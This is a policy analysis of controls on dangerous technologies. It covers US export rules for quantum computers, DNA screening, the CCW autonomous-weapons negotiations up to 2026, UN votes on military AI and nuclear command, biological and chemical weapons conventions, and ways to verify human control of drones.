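The United States began controlling exports of advanced quantum computers on 6 September 2024, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies need a Commerce Department licence to send a covered machine abroad, but they can use an exemption for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commerce Department Implements New Export Controls on Quantum Computing*. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands have adopted similar rules. Hawkins (2024), in *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing*, says the United States aims to align with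 allies to slow advances by China and other adversaries.

The thresholds combine the number of connected, working qubits with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation. The rule covers larger machines even at higher error rates.

| Working qubits | Licence needed if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100–199 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 200–349 | 20 in 10,000 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 60 in 10,000 |
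| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The control has three further steps between 350 and 1,099 qubits. It would cover a machine with 100 qubits and an error rate of 8 in 10,000, but not one with 98 qubits and the same error rate.

All of these machines are far too small to break codes. Gidney's design for factoring RSA-2048 needs nearly a million qubits, about 500 times the highest threshold. The lowest threshold is 34 qubits, few enough that an ordinary server could store an exact description of them in about 275 gigabytes of memory. A 34-qubit machine with very few errors matters because it shows that its makers can build good qubits, the difficult part of building a larger machine. The rule therefore controls the engineering needed for a dangerous machine years before anyone can build one.

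It also covers special materials, electronics and the refrigerators that cool some qubits close to absolute zero. Governments are concentrating on parts that only a few companies make, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). Focusing on scarce parts is sensible, but it restricts some designs more than others. Computers that hold single atoms with lasers don't need these refrigerators, and recent estimates suggest that they could break codes with far fewer qubits than Gidney's design.

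The controls also don't cover much of the progress in quantum computing, because American export rules generally exempt research intended for publication. Researchers openly published the better algorithms and error correction behind Gidney's lower estimate. Stopping such papers would require secrecy like that which physicists tried in 1939 and 1940, and would deprive defenders of the estimates they use to decide when to change their encryption.

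Even with that exemption, the controls create extra work for researchers. When an American laboratory shares controlled know-how with a foreign colleague, the law treats the sharing as an export to that person's country, even if the two work in the same room. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that the government added a general licence for some of this sharing, on condition that laboratories file annual reports. Laboratories using the licence don't have to apply separately for each covered colleague, but they do have to work out which conversations it covers. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, asked staff to pass its notice about the rule to affected colleagues. The burden is probably heaviest for small university groups that recruit many foreign students and have no export lawyer.

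### Which gates have something scarce behind them?

| Technology | Who operates the gate | What can get past it | Scarce item that someone could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | The developer | Open-weight models and most biological tools | Advanced chips before training; nothing once the weights are public |
| DNA orders | Suppliers and screening services | Orders to suppliers that don't screen; jobs on older benchtop machines | Custom DNA, for anyone who can't make it |
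| Drones | Export officials | Small drones and consumer parts | Nothing in the drone itself; explosives, for terrorists |
| Quantum computers | Export officials | Published research and machines built elsewhere | The machines and some specialised parts |

Quantum computers do best on this test because they are rare, expensive and hard to hide from their suppliers, so officials can count them fairly well. But they have the weakest connection to mass killing, and the controls on them have more to do with intelligence and economic competition than with WMD. Drone parts are much harder to count because they are on sale almost everywhere, and a large drone attack could kill people directly.

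Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. The restrictions can slow a rival state that wants to train its own model, but they hardly affect a person who downloads one that has already been trained.

Sales of custom DNA can be controlled, even though it is neither rare nor expensive, because few people who want it can make it themselves and the order shows the seller what the product is. Of the controls discussed here, DNA screening best combines being practical to enforce with having a real link to mass-casualty weapons. It also catches people who got their information from an open-weight model, a textbook or a colleague, as long as they still need to order DNA.

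The advantage could disappear if benchtop machines became cheap and common before governments required built-in screening. The November policy deals with new machines in federally funded laboratories. Machines sold to other buyers without screening in the meantime could stay in use for years.

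## Rules between states

DNA screening and export licences mostly restrict buyers. A government with its own laboratories and factories can avoid both, so the main outside limit on what it builds is an agreement with other governments. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 but have not agreed on any binding rules about them.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up mostly of diplomats and open to every CCW state, took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles are not legally binding, and in 2021 the CCW states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

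In 2023, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons for "a set of elements of an instrument" and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Dutch chair then wrote and repeatedly revised a "rolling text", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view.

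Most supporters want two tiers of rules. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that can't tell soldiers from civilians or whose effects the user can't predict or limit. They would allow the rest under conditions such as limits on the types of target, the area and the length of an attack, and a requirement that somebody can switch the weapon off. A drone that searches a few square kilometres of front line for tanks would probably be legal, while a swarm that hunts people through a city would probably be prohibited unless its owner could show that it reliably recognised civilians.

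The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for the same ban and criticizes the rolling text for not addressing it. This matters a great deal for the massacres that Russell and Choussat fear, because a ban on targeting people would cover a swarm no matter how good its software was, while a ban on indiscriminate weapons could lead to disputes about accuracy that outsiders can't settle.

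### How consensus weakened the mandate

*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the group finished its text on 5 September 2026 with the agreement of 128 states, which the Dutch foreign minister called an important step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the group's report as heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he also gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

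The conference that had to decide on the next step opened on 16 November and stalled the same day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed the idea.

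CCW members decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision by objecting, and supporters have to keep offering weaker wording until no state objects. Løvold traces how this happened over the last days of the conference.

| When | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty is the stated goal |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | States might only keep talking |
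| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that mainly codifies existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | It might not be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions | Legal force left open |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | No mention of negotiation or prohibitions |

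Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Guterres had used. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The expert group will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide that by consensus too, so Russia and the United States can each veto the outcome again. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the same report, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complains that states have agreed to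 talk for a fourteenth year.

The critics are right about the substance, because the mandate contains no rule and no promise of one. But it goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, since the group now has to write an instrument rather than just collect elements that one might contain.

### Who wants binding rules

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters midway through the conference, though JURIST describes these countries as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The campaign's figure of 130 covers all countries that have ever expressed support, including some outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

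Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel has long made a similar argument about existing law and adds that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

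Existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever chooses the target. But it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about when and where a weapon will fire, and at what. One government might require a commander to know only that a drone will attack "vehicles" somewhere in a district within six hours, while another might consider that reckless. Both could sincerely claim to be obeying the law, which is the best reason to write a more detailed rule.

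China has supported a ban in principle, but under the definition it gave in 2022, the ban would cover only weapons that are impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and no state can veto them. The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

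| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for the committee's newest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

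These large majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions mostly call for more discussion. They also hide some important changes in how states voted. India voted against the first resolution in committee (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023) and abstained a year later. The United States supported the early resolutions on autonomous weapons but opposed the one in 2025. It also went from supporting to opposing resolutions on military AI, warning of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control of the technology (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

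Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 states that abstained in the 2024 vote. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the other five are close to it. Countries that fear a larger army therefore resist rules on these weapons, as do the countries with the largest armies.

### A treaty without the veto

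Supporters have three ways around the CCW's consensus rule. One is Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority of members agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all countries. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 states. By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, but some of them might not want to confront the United States and Russia in this way. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the original convention. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that any state can still block a protocol.

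The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or willing states could negotiate on their own, as Canada and others did in the 1990s after CCW talks had produced only partial limits on landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban in Ottawa. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008.

The United States, Russia and China joined none of these three treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably also lack the countries with the most advanced programmes. It could still have some effect on those countries, because member states could refuse to buy, sell or host the weapons, and banks and suppliers might avoid them. The landmine treaty greatly reduced the open trade in mines, even though the largest powers did not join.

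But the landmine treaty also shows how such a ban can weaken under threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted mines to slow an invasion. A country that gives up landmines for humanitarian reasons and then takes them back would probably reason the same way about drones that still work when their radio links fail.

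### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time their governments had said this jointly. The statement is not a treaty and doesn't define human control. It covers only the decision itself, not the information used to make it.

France and Britain have gone further by promising to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). "Informing" seems to include early warning, where AI is most likely to mislead people. The United States made the same promise alongside them in 2022. It also included the wording in the first version of its voluntary declaration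 on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other countries joined that November.

The seven nuclear-armed states that Sethi counts as having some commitment to human control have therefore made promises that vary widely in scope. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on who would launch them.

Mexico brought the use of AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly's resolution of 1 December demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including the parts that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other states voluntarily how they apply these policies.

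Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted in committee against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Six of them have nuclear weapons, which is two-thirds of the states that would have to act on the resolution. France and Britain voted against it even though it cites their own policy with approval. This may be partly because explaining how a warning system works could help an enemy defeat it, while a general promise reveals no such detail. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

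The Lima statement is short but has practical value because both governments have the means to act on it. They could next extend the promise to cover the information behind the decision, as France and Britain did. They could also agree not to treat an alarm as confirmed if a single AI model had interpreted all the evidence, which would preserve the benefit of independent sensors.

### Biological weapons without inspectors, chemical weapons with them

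Diplomats wrote the Biological Weapons Convention quickly. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought they had little military use. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, so the convention does not provide for them. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

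From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. Both objections had some merit. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and because microbes multiply, a small hidden sample can matter more than a large declared stock. But the decision left the convention with a support office of only a few people.

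Chemical weapons were easier to inspect because armies needed tonnes of them, which required factories and storage sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff. Member states declare their stocks and certain industrial plants, which OPCW inspectors then visit. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Members can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, though none has ever done so.

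The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, including new molecules generated by AI software such as MegaSyn. But declarations and routine inspections depend mostly on lists of known chemicals, so inspectors would have no regular reason to look for a new nerve agent, even though it would be illegal from the start. States have updated the lists before. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after Russian agents used one in England.

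The OPCW has done more organised work on AI than the biological convention has. In 2025 its scientific advisers set up a two-year working group to study the risks of AI and how inspectors could use it. The OPCW has also funded research on using AI to analyse chemical evidence. Its members have not adopted any rules on AI models.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent most of their effort on institutions that could later deal with AI. A working group they created in 2022 has discussed verification and a permanent body to review new science. That body would be the natural place to assess biological design tools. The group missed its target of agreeing on a package by the end of 2025. According to a United Nations account of its 2024 session, the General Assembly had asked states for their views on whether an international agency for biological safety and security was feasible.

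In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system". He didn't explain how it would work. AI might help analysts check a country's declarations against scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and disease reports. Any discrepancies could guide inspections, but the convention has no inspectors.

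In 2025, the Assembly adopted its annual resolution on the biological convention without a vote. Its resolution on the chemical convention passed by 155 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions, after separate votes on 13 paragraphs. Governments probably find it easier to agree about the biological convention because it has no inspectors who could accuse them of breaking it.

No major disarmament forum treats quantum computing as a WMD problem. None of the 63 drafts before the First Committee in 2025 mentioned it in the title, although one dealt with the role of science and technology in general. The forum that comes closest is probably the G7-led partnership against WMD, for which Vestergaard wrote, but it funds projects and does not make law. Governments deal with quantum computers through export controls and new encryption standards, which is reasonable as long as the main danger is that these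 computers could expose secrets.

### Checking what a weapon's software does

Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but they can't see from outside whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks, and a software update can change this overnight. An army could also show inspectors one version of the program and load another after they leave. Few armies would let inspectors examine the code, because it would reveal how the weapon recognises targets, and so how to fool it.

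A drone's wreckage can hold some evidence of whether a person steered it. Ukrainian specialists could tell that nobody had steered the Russian V2Us they examined in late 2025, because the drones had no modem. A treaty could require a working data link on every armed drone, and investigators could check wreckage for one. But a link doesn't prove that anyone used it, and armies removed the links because of jamming.

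The pace of an attack is another clue. Suppose 100 drones hit 100 separate targets within two minutes. At 15 seconds per target, checking them all during the attack would take at least 13 people. If investigators could show that the unit had only three operators, they could conclude that the drones chose some targets themselves or that people approved some beforehand. Satellite images of the targets from the previous day might help show which.

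In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control without giving away military secrets. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would compute a "hash" of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash with an international body. If another state later accused the army of an unlawful attack, the army would open that one record, and inspectors would compute the hash again. A match would prove that nobody had changed the record since the deposit.

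The method would be most useful to a government that was complying and wanted to show it, and it could calm a dispute. It would fall short of full verification because it would not prove that the record was honest in the first place, or that the army had no weapons outside the system. An operator who approved every target without looking would also produce a perfect record.

Other proposals rely on openness. The laws of war already require many states to review whether new weapons are legal. States could publish how they conduct these reviews, or invite each other to watch weapons tests. A standing team of investigators could examine suspicious attacks, as the OPCW does with chemical ones. These measures would make cheating a little riskier, but none would reliably find hidden software.

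### The military case against binding limits

Both sides in the war in Ukraine want autonomy mainly because of jamming, and a rule requiring a person to be involved in every attack would leave their drones exposed to it. Speed is another reason for autonomy. Warships have had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Defending a city against hundreds of drones raises the same problem.

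Weak verification makes these worries worse. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could accept the risk that a rival was cheating. An army that gave up autonomous drones while its enemy secretly kept them could lose ground within days. A government that expects to be invaded has good reason to refuse that risk, particularly when the likely invader has just objected in Geneva to the word "negotiate".

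The two-tier proposal partly addresses this. States could keep automatic defences against missiles and drones, since these mostly fire at objects in a limited area. Commanders would also lose little by giving up weapons whose effects they can't predict, because such weapons might hit their own troops. The hardest case is a drone that finds and attacks soldiers along a front line under heavy jamming. The ICRC would prohibit such drones, but an outnumbered army might want them more than any other weapon.

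States might therefore find it easier to start with a narrower ban on autonomous attacks against people in towns and cities, and on supplying armed groups with weapons for such attacks. This would address the mass killing of civilians more directly than a general rule on autonomy, and frontline armies would give up less. But even if everyone complied, the ban would not prevent drone attacks in which people choose the targets. The Russian drone operators who attacked civilians around Kherson chose their victims themselves, and were already breaking existing law.
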